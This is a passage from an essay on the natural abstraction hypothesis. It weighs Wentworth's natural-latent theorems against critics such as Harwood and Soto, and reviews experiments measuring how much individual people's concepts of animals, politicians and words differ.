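The theorems concern what information a latent contains, not whether anyone can use it. Jenner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of the kind used in cryptography, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Bob's latent could likewise determine Alice's without Bob being able to work hers out in practice. Wentworth agreed that his results at that time didn't address how minds encode abstractions. The later paper similarly acknowledges that people who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

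The theorems also don't show that a learner will find a natural latent, though they give some reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. A mind that needs to predict one thing from another, but can store or pass on only a little information, therefore benefits from keeping only the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, which makes it useful when one source of information is missing or misleading. Both limits apply to people, who forget most of what they see and often have to recognise things from a glimpse. But the paper offers these points as intuitions, and they don't show how much experience a child would need. The broader claim that a capable mind can pick up any natural abstraction needs separate support.

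Another difficulty is that observations can determine a latent only approximately. A thousand flips narrow down a coin's bias without determining it exactly, and a squeeze gives only a fair idea of how ripe an avocado is. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser version of redundancy that fits such cases better. Under this version, each observable alone must provide about as much information about the latent as both observables together, but the guarantee of translation is weaker.

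They conjectured that wherever a latent meets the looser condition, there is also one that meets the strict condition about as well. The conjecture's history is a reason for some caution. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof after four months of work, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. A note at the top now reports a new proof, found a year later. If that proof holds up, the guarantee will cover many more of the graded concepts people use.

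### Who decides what the observables are

All of these results take X₁ and X₂ as given, and Jenner, Lang and Chan object that a different choice of variables can change them completely. In their example, two particles are always either both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. If the observables are the particles' positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But one could also describe the system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theorems don't determine which is right.

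Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world over others. A variable that mixes the states of five widely separated places makes little sense, and an evolved creature would not normally perceive one. People can still describe each small region however they like, but he argued that this doesn't affect which abstractions are natural.

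One of the critics replied that he was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although that description isn't local. He also pointed out that many small, overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that mixes everything together.

Wentworth's reply is convincing for two people looking at the same loaf. Light from the left half and light from the right half land on different parts of the eye, and nobody sees the sum and difference of the two halves. The reply is less convincing for subjects that people learn about through figures and reports. One economist might describe two regions by their separate incomes, and another by their average income and the gap between them. If a boom raises both incomes by the same amount, it may be possible to detect the boom from either region's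 income, so it is redundant in the first economist's description. It is not redundant in the second's, because it changes the average but not the gap. Neither economist has made a mistake, and neither locality nor the human eye gives a reason to prefer one description. Disagreements between experts, which Maxwell counted among his evidence, may sometimes begin with such a choice of description.

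## The view that shared concepts come from similar observers

If nearly every economist lists two regional economies separately, even though neither locality nor visual appearance favours that description over others, they probably agree because of their similar training and data. They went to similar universities, and they get their figures from statistical offices that publish by region. People in general may likewise share concepts because they have much the same senses, needs and upbringing, and the structure of the world may have little to do with it.

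Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when two minds share abstractions, this is "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves".

### Four ways to make two minds differ

Harwood asks when a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept that two minds with different abstractions refute it. He considers four kinds of difference and expects the defender to explain each away.

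Harwood starts with the senses. In his example, two systems explore the same place with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first develops a concept of blue. Hardly anyone would count this against the hypothesis, because the second system never received information about colour. Harwood suspects that for any concept, one could design a sensor that would stop a mind from forming it.

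People's concepts also depend on their surroundings. A man from North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, presumably has no concept of a laptop. That would be a problem for the hypothesis only if he moved to a city, spent ten hours a day programming on a laptop and still had no concept of one.

Minds also work under different constraints. A mind with unlimited memory and speed could model every detail of the world and would not need abstractions. A tarantula's mind is too limited to form a good concept of Bulgaria, however much information it received about the country.

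Finally, minds have different goals. Mice presumably recognise the vibrations of a cat coming up behind them, and honeybees recognise the dance that means there is nectar 40 metres away. People don't acquire either concept by default. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that people can learn what the dance means. Harwood replies that only people who wanted to understand bees ever learned it, and that it took them years. He thinks it is misleading to call convergence natural if it happens only when one mind sets out to study the other.

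Humans are alike in all four respects, at least compared with bees and tarantulas. Harwood's view therefore also predicts that toddlers learn thousands of words quickly and that adults understand each other, so these facts don't count against it.

### The pixel game

Most of these examples involve several differences at once. Bees have different eyes, brains and goals from people, so it is hard to say which difference explains their concepts. Harwood invented a game in which only the goal changes.

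The board has six rows of six squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps it receives a score, and the board resets to a random pattern.

System A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. It could store two instructions for each square, one for white and one for black, which makes 72 in total. If its training penalises long programs, it will do better with four instructions that mention only a square's colour and which half it is in, and "top half" will then be one of its abstractions.

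System B is identical except that it gets a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner four-by-four block. Harwood expects it to develop the concepts "outer rim" and "middle square", and to have no use for "top half".

Each half of the board contains ten of the 20 rim squares and eight of the 16 middle squares. Knowing which half a square is in therefore gives no information about whether it is on the rim, so neither system could express the other's concept.

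The game shows that different goals are enough to produce different concepts. But it is a poor model of the world because the starting boards are random. If each square's colour is independent of the others, no square helps to predict any other, and a natural latent would have nothing to summarise. All the structure comes from the scoring rules. A commenter under the essay made much the same objection, and added that if both systems played on one board, A would have to learn about the rim to predict B's next move.

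That addition matters for people, who spend much of their time predicting each other. Someone with no interest in football may still need the concept of offside to understand why her family is shouting at the television. Living together can give people the same concepts even when nothing outside human society corresponds to them, and this supports Harwood more than it supports the hypothesis.

A small change to the game would make the same concept useful to both systems. Suppose the starting boards consist of two-by-two blocks, each a single colour, and the player sees only the square under its cursor and receives a small penalty for every move. Seeing one square would then reveal the colour of the other three in its block. Both systems would save moves by keeping track of blocks, whichever squares they wanted to turn black, though they would still differ over halves and rims. The natural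 abstraction hypothesis is about concepts like "block", and Harwood's original game has no concepts of this kind.

### Gas pressure and the observer's senses

A gas is a harder case for Harwood because it has plenty of structure of its own. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) is a conversation between Martín Soto and Wentworth about whether even gas pressure depends on the observer. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept only for creatures that care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

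Wentworth disagreed. He argued that she has to predict the particle's position from what she can measure now, and that after a short time the only measurements that help are the usual ones, such as pressure, temperature and volume. He allowed an exception if she wants to know only some very fine digit of the position, because then no measurement will help and she needs no abstraction.

Better senses would change this very little, as a rough calculation shows. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's path by roughly a hundred, so an observer needs about two more decimal digits of precision for every extra collision she wants to predict. A molecule has several billion collisions a second. An instrument ten billion times as precise as her old one would therefore extend her forecast by about five collisions, or less than a billionth of a second.

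Soto wasn't satisfied. Pressure and the position of the particle each sort the possible states of the gas into groups, and he argued that the two groupings can be unrelated, like the halves and the rim in Harwood's game. Wentworth answered that observers can't choose which groupings to track. Their senses determine what they can distinguish, and they can choose only how much of that information to throw away.

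On this reply, observers with different goals can still share the concept of pressure, but the concept depends on their senses. Soto himself concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an observer with other senses could make other distinctions, and the best summary of those might be different. Wentworth agreed.

It seems to conflict with John Wentworth's later claim, in *The Plan*, that the summary of a gas is the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if, as the calculation suggests, no realistic observer has senses precise enough to overcome the collisions. But an observer may still need extra variables. Suppose a box contains two isotopes of neon, and only one of two chemists has a mass spectrometer to tell them apart. Her summary needs everything on the other chemist's list, plus the proportion of each isotope. Better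 senses add a concept here without changing the old ones, which is a much milder kind of dependence on the observer than Harwood describes.

Wentworth hopes to understand AI systems by finding natural abstractions inside them. Soto then asked why he wasn't worried that a system's goals might give it concepts people couldn't follow, for example if it came to care about some obscure molecular pattern. Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. He described a board game whose players find out how to win only late in the game. Until then, their best policy is to gather resources and information and build tools that would be useful for almost any goal. Such players learn many abstractions in advance and can pick up others once they know what they need. He thinks people, likewise, don't track every natural abstraction but could learn basically any of them if they had to.

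Soto found this reasonable. People can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera and then reason about heat almost as though they saw it. Two capable observers would both keep extending what they can observe in this way, and he expected the effects of their original senses and goals to fade, though he would eventually like more quantitative arguments for this.

Childhood is much like the board game. A six-year-old doesn't know whether she will be a nurse or a plumber, so she has good reason to learn concepts that would be useful in either job. She has less reason to once she has chosen. If Wentworth is right, people should agree most closely on the concepts they acquired early, and less on those they learned for their work. We should then expect roughly the kind of quarrels that Maxwell's academics have.

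### Wentworth's answer to the four conditions

Wentworth replied to Harwood in the comments under *Abstractions are not Natural*. He accepted only one of the four conditions, that the two minds must live in mostly the same environment.

He doesn't think observers need similar senses to converge on the same concepts, but he expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be. People have no organ for detecting radio waves or ultraviolet light, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

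He also doesn't think minds need similar constraints or goals to converge. If minds with different constraints and goals failed to converge, he would count that as one of the clearest ways for the hypothesis to turn out false. But this applies only if the goals and constraints reward fairly general abilities and the minds actually acquire them, which excludes tarantulas, honeybees, and both systems in the pixel game.

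For weaker or more specialised minds, he relies instead on the idea that an environment has a discrete set of abstractions and each mind uses some of them. A fully general mind has to be able to use nearly all of them, though it may learn some only when it needs them. Two weaker minds will have more of these abstractions in common if they have similar senses or goals.

Harwood then asked whether unnatural abstractions are impossible to use or just useless. Wentworth said a mind could do without natural abstractions in two ways. It could simulate the world in full detail, which would be accurate but take exponentially more computation, or it could use abstractions that don't fit the world and make bad predictions. Reasoning correctly without so much computation requires natural abstractions. So constraints matter in his account as well, since a mind with unlimited computation would have no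 reason to converge on the same abstractions as other minds.

This reply is in tension with what he told Soto, which was that an observer's senses help determine which abstractions are natural. The reply gives each environment a single set of natural abstractions, and the observer's senses affect only which of them it uses. The two positions can be reconciled if the set contains whatever minds would find natural after extending their senses far enough. But people have extended their senses only partway. Nobody had a concept of infrared light before William Herschel detected it in 1800, and nobody knows what today's instruments miss. What is natural for people therefore still depends partly on the senses and instruments they share. Robert Adragna, who studied the assumptions behind the hypothesis during a research fellowship, lists as an open question how natural abstractions can be universal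 and also depend on observers and goals.

Adragna raises another difficulty, that there may be a vast number of natural latents. Dogs have things in common, but so do the members of any smaller group of dogs. Fifty dogs can form 2⁵⁰ groups, more than a quadrillion, and each group might have its own latent. If so, something else has to explain why people all learned "dog" and not "these nine dogs". Harwood could say that human interests explain it.

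A defender can answer that what all dogs have in common is useful to know wherever there are dogs, while what nine of them have in common is useful only near those nine. Most minds will therefore need the general concept more often. Someone who lives with one of the nine, Rex, is an exception, and she has a detailed concept of him that her neighbours lack. This seems right to me about dogs, but it depends on where observers spend their time as well as on what dogs are like.

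### The lack of independent minds

The requirement of general ability makes the dispute hard to settle by observation. Humans are the only animals that clearly meet it, and all humans have nearly the same senses, brains and needs. The artificial systems that come closest learned largely from text and photographs made by people. The photographs mostly record light that human eyes can see, and they show things that people found interesting. If such a system has a concept of a car, it may have learned it from the structure of cars or from the way people photograph and describe them.

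People are also all about the same size, a similarity that Harwood doesn't list. A bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest almost at once, because at its scale the drag of the water is far stronger than its momentum, and its weight hardly affects it. Even a very intelligent bacterium would have little use for the concepts "heavy" or "coasting to a stop". Physicists also use different theories at different scales, and the concepts of one don't always carry over neatly to the next. Agreement among people might then reflect the structure of the world, but only at the scale of things that people can pick up or walk around.

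Some critics go further and argue that the description of a gas already involves a human choice. To calculate the gas's entropy in classical physics, physicists divide the possible positions and velocities of its molecules into small cells and count them, and classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because changing the size adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of a given quantity of gas. The differences between states, which are what experiments measure, stay the same. The choice of which large-scale quantities to measure matters more, but an argument based on that choice repeats Soto's point about the senses.

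### Biases in how children learn words

Psychologists have a more specific explanation of human agreement. Children might guess what a parent means by "apple" because they all start with the same biases. They tend to assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it or its colour (the whole-object bias). They tend to extend the word to things of the same kind rather than things that merely go with the first one (the taxonomic bias). For solid objects, they also tend to extend it to things of the same shape, ignoring size and material (the shape bias).

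Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson (1984), in *Children's Sensitivity to Constraints on Word Meaning*, tested the taxonomic bias. They showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of something, such as a cow, and two other pictures, such as a pig and some milk. When they asked the children to find another one that was the same, the children chose the picture of the same kind of thing, such as the pig, 25% of the time. Other children, who heard a made-up name for the cow and had to find another thing with that name, chose it 65% of the time. With two- and three-year-olds and closer matches, such as two kinds of shoe, the made-up name raised the figure from 59% to 83%.

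So children grouped the same pictures differently depending on whether they heard a word. If every child has this tendency, children will agree about what words mean even if the tendency has nothing to do with how the world is organised. Suppose a scene allows a thousand possible meanings, and every child tries them in the same order. All the children will choose the same meaning, however arbitrary the order. If they chose at random, two children would agree one time in a thousand.

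This is probably the strongest explanation of agreement that doesn't rely on the structure of the world, because it accounts for the quick word learning that Wentworth uses as evidence. But the biases can't be the whole explanation. The taxonomic bias is only a tendency, since a third of the older children's choices still went to things like the milk. Something else also has to supply the objects and kinds that the biases apply to. A child who looks for another thing of the same kind must already see a cow and a pig as alike, and a bias towards whole objects only helps a child who can already tell where one object ends and the next begins.

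A defender of the hypothesis can argue that these biases evolved because they suited the structure of the world. The parts of a cup move together, so someone who sees the handle move knows where the rest has gone. Natural latents summarise this kind of redundant information. A solid object also keeps its shape when the light changes or somebody turns it over. If so, people are alike because they all descend from creatures that had to cope with solid objects, and the world explains why the observers are similar.

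Children may also learn some of the biases. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Linda Smith, Susan Jones, Barbara Landau and colleagues (2002) spent seven weeks teaching a small group of 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories, each made up of objects that had the same shape but differed in other ways. Afterwards, these toddlers extended the names of new objects by shape, while untrained toddlers of the same age did not. A child could pick up the shape bias the same way in ordinary life, since shape is a good guide to what many early words refer to. It is less clear whether she would be learning about the objects themselves or about how adults group them, because the words she hears already reflect adult groupings.

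The appeal to evolution also has a limit, because a bias can suit the world well and still be peculiar to one species. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors survive and have children, which is only a small part of what one could know about the world. Their colour vision, for example, may have helped them find ripe fruit. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while people have three, so these birds can distinguish colours that look identical to a person.

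### How far concepts move

Both sides accept that the observer and the world both matter. One commenter under Harwood's essay described the hypothesis as the claim that people's shared environment explains more of their ability to communicate than their internal similarities do. Agreement among similar people in similar places can't show how much each contributes. To find out, one has to change the observer and see how much the concepts change.

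The pixel game shows that the answer can depend on how the goal changes. Suppose a player's score is a weighted average of A's rule and B's, and the weight on B's rule rises slowly from zero. The two rules reward the same colour on 18 of the squares and opposite colours on the other 18. Where they differ, the player scores best by following the rule with more weight, so the best final board is A's until the weight on B's rule passes one half, and B's after that. The categories the player needs thus change all at once even though the goal changes smoothly, as one would expect from the discreteness claim.

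But one can also change the rule one square at a time. A scoring rule could require any of 2³⁶ final boards, about 69 billion, and nothing about a random board prevents two players from having rules that differ on a single square, in which case they would need categories that differ on that square. Wentworth claims that most of the real world is more like the gas, where the same quantities remain useful even if an observer's senses improve tenfold or a billionfold.

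Alex Altair suggested to Harwood that small changes in goals might alter a mind's abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in its abstractions would require vastly different goals. Nobody has yet said how to measure differences in goals or in abstractions, but the two views still predict different patterns among people. If Harwood is right, people's concepts should differ more or less in proportion to how much their senses, circumstances and aims differ. If Wentworth is right, people who differ in these ways should differ in how many concepts they have, but the concepts they share should be nearly the same.

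## How much people's concepts differ when measured

Both predictions are about individuals, so testing them requires recording what particular people think and asking each person more than once. If someone says a penguin is more like a chicken one day and more like a whale the next, their disagreement with another person may be no greater than the variation in their own answers.

Marti, Wu and colleagues met both requirements in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant was assigned a single target. Someone assigned the penguin, for example, saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar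 to a penguin. Every pair came up twice. Each of the ten animals and ten politicians was the target for about 90 people.

Participants gave the same answer both times on 88% of the pairs (their retest reliability), so few of them were guessing. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group the people who judged each target by the similarity of their answers, and found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, senior author Celeste Kidd put this chance at about 12% for penguins.

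Marti and colleagues estimated how many groups their sample had missed and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Marti's doctoral thesis, *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (2021), gives a figure of about a dozen. If most people who talk about penguins really have different concepts of them, the natural abstraction hypothesis faces a serious problem, because animals ought to be among the easiest things to agree about.

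### What 50% agreement could mean

Marti and colleagues also report that reliability between people averaged 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question. That would be surprising, because two people who answered by tossing coins would also agree half the time.

But the figure can't be a simple rate of agreement. Suppose a share *p* of people say that a penguin is more like a chicken, and the rest say that it is more like a whale. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

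p² + (1 − p)²

When a question has two possible answers, the chance that two randomly chosen people agree is 50% if the answers split evenly and higher for any other split. It is 58% for a 70–30 split and 82% for a 90–10 split. In a sample of 90 people, the minimum is about 49% because nobody is paired with themselves, so the chance can't fall to 33%.

The main text of the article doesn't explain how the 50% was calculated. It may be a score on which zero means chance and 100% means perfect agreement. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, for example, measures reliability between people as the average correlation between their judgements, and a correlation of 0.5 is well above chance. Cohen's kappa, a common score for yes-or-no questions, is similar. If the 50% were a kappa, and two people would agree half the time by chance, they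 would have given the same answer 75% of the time.

That 75% should be compared with 88%, the rate at which one person agrees with herself, rather than with 100%, because even two people with identical concepts would occasionally slip. If slips are random, raw agreement of 75% implies that two people's settled opinions match on about 83% of the questions. The 83% isn't a finding, because it depends on a guess about the score, but it shows that the published 50% is compatible with people agreeing about most things.

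### Counting the groups

The estimate of ten to thirty variants comes from a model called a Chinese restaurant process and doesn't depend on the 50% figure. In the model, people enter a restaurant one at a time. Each newcomer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with the same probability as joining a table of one. The tables represent the groups, and this rule favours a few large ones.

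The model scores each arrangement of people at tables by how well it fits both the rule and the answers. An arrangement fits the answers well if people at the same table answered similarly, allowing for the inconsistency expected from the 88% retest figure. A computer program moves people between tables thousands of times to find the arrangements that fit best overall.

The rule's bias towards few groups is weaker than it sounds. For 90 people, it produces about five groups on average before taking any answers into account, and it puts everyone in one group only once in 90 times. The answers affect the final count much more than the rule does, since Marti and colleagues got similar counts when they gave every possible grouping the same starting probability.

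The assumed level of inconsistency is a bigger concern, and Marti and colleagues examined its effect in a supplementary analysis. If people with the same concept agree on 88% of answers, two of them will differ on ten or more of the 36 pairs about one time in 120. If they agree on only 80%, this will happen about one time in six. So ten differences look like evidence of two concepts under the first assumption, but like ordinary inconsistency under the second.

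The 88% may also be too high, because both answers came from the same short session and some participants probably remembered their first answer. If people are less consistent from one week to the next, the model has counted some temporary differences in people's answers as different concepts.

To estimate how many variants exist outside the sample, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many kinds of beetle only once can infer that there are others she hasn't caught at all. The basic formula is

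estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction based on groups of three and four.

The formula is very sensitive to the number of groups with only one member. Suppose 90 people form 12 groups, four with one member and two with two members. The estimated total is 16 groups. If three people in the larger groups had instead clicked at random, and the model had put each in a group of one, there would be 15 groups, seven with one member, and the estimate would rise to 27. Marti and colleagues excluded no participants, so a few careless participants could have had a large effect.

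### Why the counts differ so much between studies

*Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) used the same kind of model in an earlier experiment, which asked 104 people to classify deliberately awkward cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. When a question was repeated in slightly different words, participants gave the same answer as before 86% of the time. The experiment found only about five variants per word, though one would expect awkward cases to reveal more variants than questions about finches. It made no difference whether the word was political, like "justice", or an ordinary noun, like "day".

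The estimate of five is hardly more than the restaurant rule would produce without any data. About 46 people judged each word after exclusions, and the rule gives an average of 4.4 tables for that many people. A different rule, which treated every arrangement as equally likely at the start, raised the estimate to seven.

De Deyne, Warner and Perfors (2023), in *Common words, uncommon meanings*, found even fewer variants. Their participants rated how strongly they associated adjectives with 42 nouns, including "koala", "regime" and "slime". A different clustering model put everyone in a single group for 29 of the nouns, and in at most four groups for the rest.

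| Experiment | People per word | Different judgements per person per word | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marti and colleagues, similarity | about 90 | 36 | 5–13 for animals, 9–19 for politicians |
| Marti and colleagues, features | about 100 | 105 | 6–11 for animals, 6–16 for politicians |
| Martí and colleagues (2019) | about 46 | 10 | about 5 |
| De Deyne and colleagues | 86 | 15–22 | 1–4 |

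These numbers can't all measure the same thing. De Deyne and colleagues removed 21 people whose ratings had little in common with the group average. This excludes careless participants, but also anyone whose concepts are truly unusual. Their model also allows broad groups, so two people who differ a good deal can belong to the same group if other people fall between them.

The gap matters because Wentworth thinks concepts come in discrete versions. Suppose people differ only in how much weight they give to whether an animal lives in the sea, and this weight varies smoothly from person to person. Someone who gives it slightly more weight than another person will judge one pair of animals differently, and someone who gives it slightly more again will judge another pair differently. These people form no natural groups, but a model that assumes groups will still sort them into some. If it cut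 the range into eight equal parts, two random people would have a 12.5% chance of being counted as sharing a concept, which is about the figure Kidd gives for penguins. People just on either side of a cut would still agree on nearly everything.

Marti and colleagues also plotted their participants on a plane using t-SNE, which places people with similar answers close together. The groups in the plots mostly matched those from the model, and they consider this a check on both methods. But t-SNE can produce clumps from data that vary smoothly, and both methods used the same answers.

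The 2019 experiment provides somewhat better evidence that the variants are few. If everyone's concept were unique, more questions should have revealed more variants, but the estimated number of variants stayed about the same as the number of sentences increased from two to ten. But that is a short range, and Marti and colleagues think their own experiment would have found more variants with more questions. A better test would be to fit one model in which people's concepts fall into groups and another in which they vary smoothly, then see which better predicts answers that were left out of the fitting.

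### Comparing penguins in different respects

How similar people judge two things to be depends on which features they compare, such as how a dolphin and a shark swim. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1993 paper by Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner. They argue that it matters little for their purpose, because people who give different answers must differ in some way.

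People can judge similarity differently without having different concepts. Suppose Ann and Ben know exactly the same facts about penguins, and each question asks them which of two other animals is more similar to a penguin. Ann judges similarity by what kind of animal it is, and Ben by where it lives. The other animals are five birds that don't live in the sea and four sea animals that aren't birds, which makes 36 possible pairs. In the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs with one of each, Ann chooses the bird and Ben chooses the sea animal. They give opposite answers to those 20 questions even though both know which animals are birds and which live in the sea.

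Ann and Ben would each repeat their own answers on a retest, so retesting would not reveal that they had interpreted the questions differently, and any reasonable clustering model would put them in different groups. If the questions had asked "Which is more closely related to a penguin?", Ben would probably have answered like Ann.

Agreement also depends on the target. If Ann and Ben judged a finch instead, they would both find the birds on the list other than the penguin a better answer, and would agree far more often. The penguin may have seemed so divisive because it is a bird that swims.

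This sort of disagreement is little evidence against the hypothesis, which allows each person to have several natural concepts and to use whichever suits the question. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single scale of how alike things are. Some of the variation may also come from how people interpreted the instructions, which didn't specify in what respect to compare things.

### Whether a seal is graceful

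Marti and colleagues ran a second experiment that didn't use comparisons. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, which produced 105 for each set. Another 1,000 people then said whether each adjective applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. They answered every question twice, and gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases.

The model again found several groups for every target. Marti and colleagues report that the counts for each word closely matched those from the first experiment, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. This is weak evidence of a match, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of roughly the same size. Two unrelated lists that each average 11, with a standard deviation of 4, would score about 0.88.

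Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether they are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but people disagreed about whether he is interesting.

People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful may have the same concept of a seal but different standards of grace. Marti and colleagues accept that differences in what the adjectives mean could explain their results, though they point out that on some theories the meaning of "seal" depends on such features. Whether a penguin is heavy also depends on the comparison, since it is heavy for a bird but light for a sea animal. People may also share a concept but hold different beliefs about the animal, such as whether fish feel pain. Kidd suggests that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy because they have never lifted one.

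The experiment is therefore good evidence that people associate different things with the same word. Whether those associations are part of the concept depends partly on how "concept" is defined. The hypothesis is about summaries that help people predict things, and "slippery" belongs in such a summary more clearly than "graceful" does.

### Guessing how many people agree

For each similarity judgement, participants in the first experiment guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The average guess was close to two thirds almost regardless of how many people actually agreed, although it rose for the most popular answers. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority.

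Scientific American reported that the proportion who agreed was usually much smaller than two thirds, which is true of unusual answers but can't be true of the average participant. Suppose 90 people out of 100 choose the chicken, ten choose the whale, and all of them guess that 67 will agree. The ten greatly overestimate how many people share their answer, while the other 90 underestimate it. Averaged over everyone, the true level of agreement is 82%, so the typical guess is too low.

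The results show more clearly that people are bad at telling which of their judgements are widely shared. This may be why people with different concepts of a mug, like the flatmates, can go for years without noticing the difference.

### What averages hide

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, came to a very different conclusion from Marti and colleagues. They measured how people organise 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians, in three ways. The first used lists of features from an older study of Belgian students, who had worked in Dutch. In the second, 18 American online workers chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a target word. In the third, ten more American workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of concepts on a seven-point scale.

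Suresh and colleagues used each set of data to calculate how far apart the 30 concepts were, then checked how well the distances matched. The distances from the feature lists accounted for 96% of the variation in those from the three-word task and 84% of the variation in those from the ratings. The distances from the three-word task and the ratings shared 72% of their variation. The researchers concluded that human concepts of concrete objects are "remarkably robust" to differences in task, language and culture.

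The choice of concepts makes high figures easy to get. Slightly more than half of the 435 pairs consist of a tool and a reptile or amphibian, which people agree are dissimilar. Suppose two groups of people both place these mixed pairs six units further apart than pairs from the same category, and their distances otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of one unit. Each group's distances would still account for 81% of the variation in the other's. In the actual results, tools and reptiles were also far apart, with comparatively little structure within either category.

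Suresh and colleagues also report that two people agreed on average 75% of the time in the three-word task. In about 52% of randomly chosen questions, one option is the same kind of thing as the target and the other isn't, so the answer is easy. If people agreed on 95% of the easy questions, they must have agreed on only about 54% of the rest. If they agreed on 90% of the easy ones, the figure for the rest is 59%. So although the study found very stable concepts in groups, it suggests that two individuals agree only slightly more often than chance about which reptiles are most alike.

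Groups can match so well when individuals don't because averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each person. If the ratings of two individuals have an average correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average over *N* people is

R = Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

In the study by De Deyne and colleagues, ratings averaged over 88 people had a reliability of 0.98. Putting *R* = 0.98 and *N* = 88 into the formula gives an *r* of about 0.36, so two individuals' ratings were only modestly alike despite the high reliability of the average.

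Averaging can also hide stable disagreements. Suppose half the people in Brussels think like Ann and half like Ben, and the same is true in Boston. The two cities' averages would match exactly, with the penguin about as close to the robin as to the whale, but no one in either city thinks of penguins that way. The match would show that the cities have the same mix of opinions, but not that their residents share a concept.

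Data from single individuals can make people's concepts look more different than they are. If one person's ratings this week and next week correlate at only 0.6, then the ratings of two people with identical concepts will also correlate at about 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.36 between people would then mean an underlying correlation of 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6. De Deyne and colleagues didn't ask anyone to repeat their ratings, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference between their participants would have remained if they had.

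Gallant Lab's *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) describes a method for comparing individuals' brain maps without averaging them together. The paper reports robust differences in how people's brains represent concepts. According to the paper, these differences reflect cognitive traits unique to each person. A difference between two brain maps doesn't necessarily mean a difference between concepts, because two brains might encode the same information in different layouts.

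### From clear examples to abstract words

People agree most about which broad kind of thing a familiar object is, and about its obvious features. Everyone who knows the words can tell a tool from a reptile and knows that seals have no feathers. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who was not involved in the penguin study, told Scientific American that "there's something that's shared", but that what people associate with a word may vary more than she had thought.

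People agree less about things near the edge of a category. In 1973, the linguist William Labov varied the height and width of a container and asked people whether it was a cup or a bowl. According to Martí and colleagues, people largely agreed about the extreme shapes and disagreed about those in between. Later work found the same pattern with other categories. This fits Wentworth's picture of clusters with stray points between them.

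In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested whether people also differ over clear examples. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the shape of the mouth. First, 253 people took turns adjusting one feature at a time, trying to make the face as happy, as sad or as hard to read as possible, depending on their group. Another 684 people then rated the resulting faces for six emotions.

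As one would expect, people disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces expressed a good or bad emotion. But they disagreed more about how happy the happy faces were than about how happy the ambiguous faces were. They agreed more when a label obviously didn't fit, as when judging how sad a happy face was. Liu and colleagues suggest it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is.

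This is some evidence that people disagree about clear cases, but they disagree about how well the word fits, not whether it fits. If one person rates a smiling face as fairly happy and another rates it as extremely happy, both would still call it happy. Each person also rated each face only once, so the ratings don't separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency within each person. Nobody has yet found people disagreeing about whether a word applies to a clear case, such as whether a trout is a fish.

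People seem to disagree more about abstract words than concrete ones, though the evidence is mixed. Xiaosha Wang and Yanchao Bi reported in 2021 that differences between individuals increase as words become more abstract. Liu and colleagues give "relationship" and "scenery" as examples from that study. Marti and colleagues found more variation for politicians than for animals, but politicians aren't abstract, and people have stronger feelings about them. In the 2019 experiment, "justice" had as many variants as "day", though the questions about both were deliberately hard.

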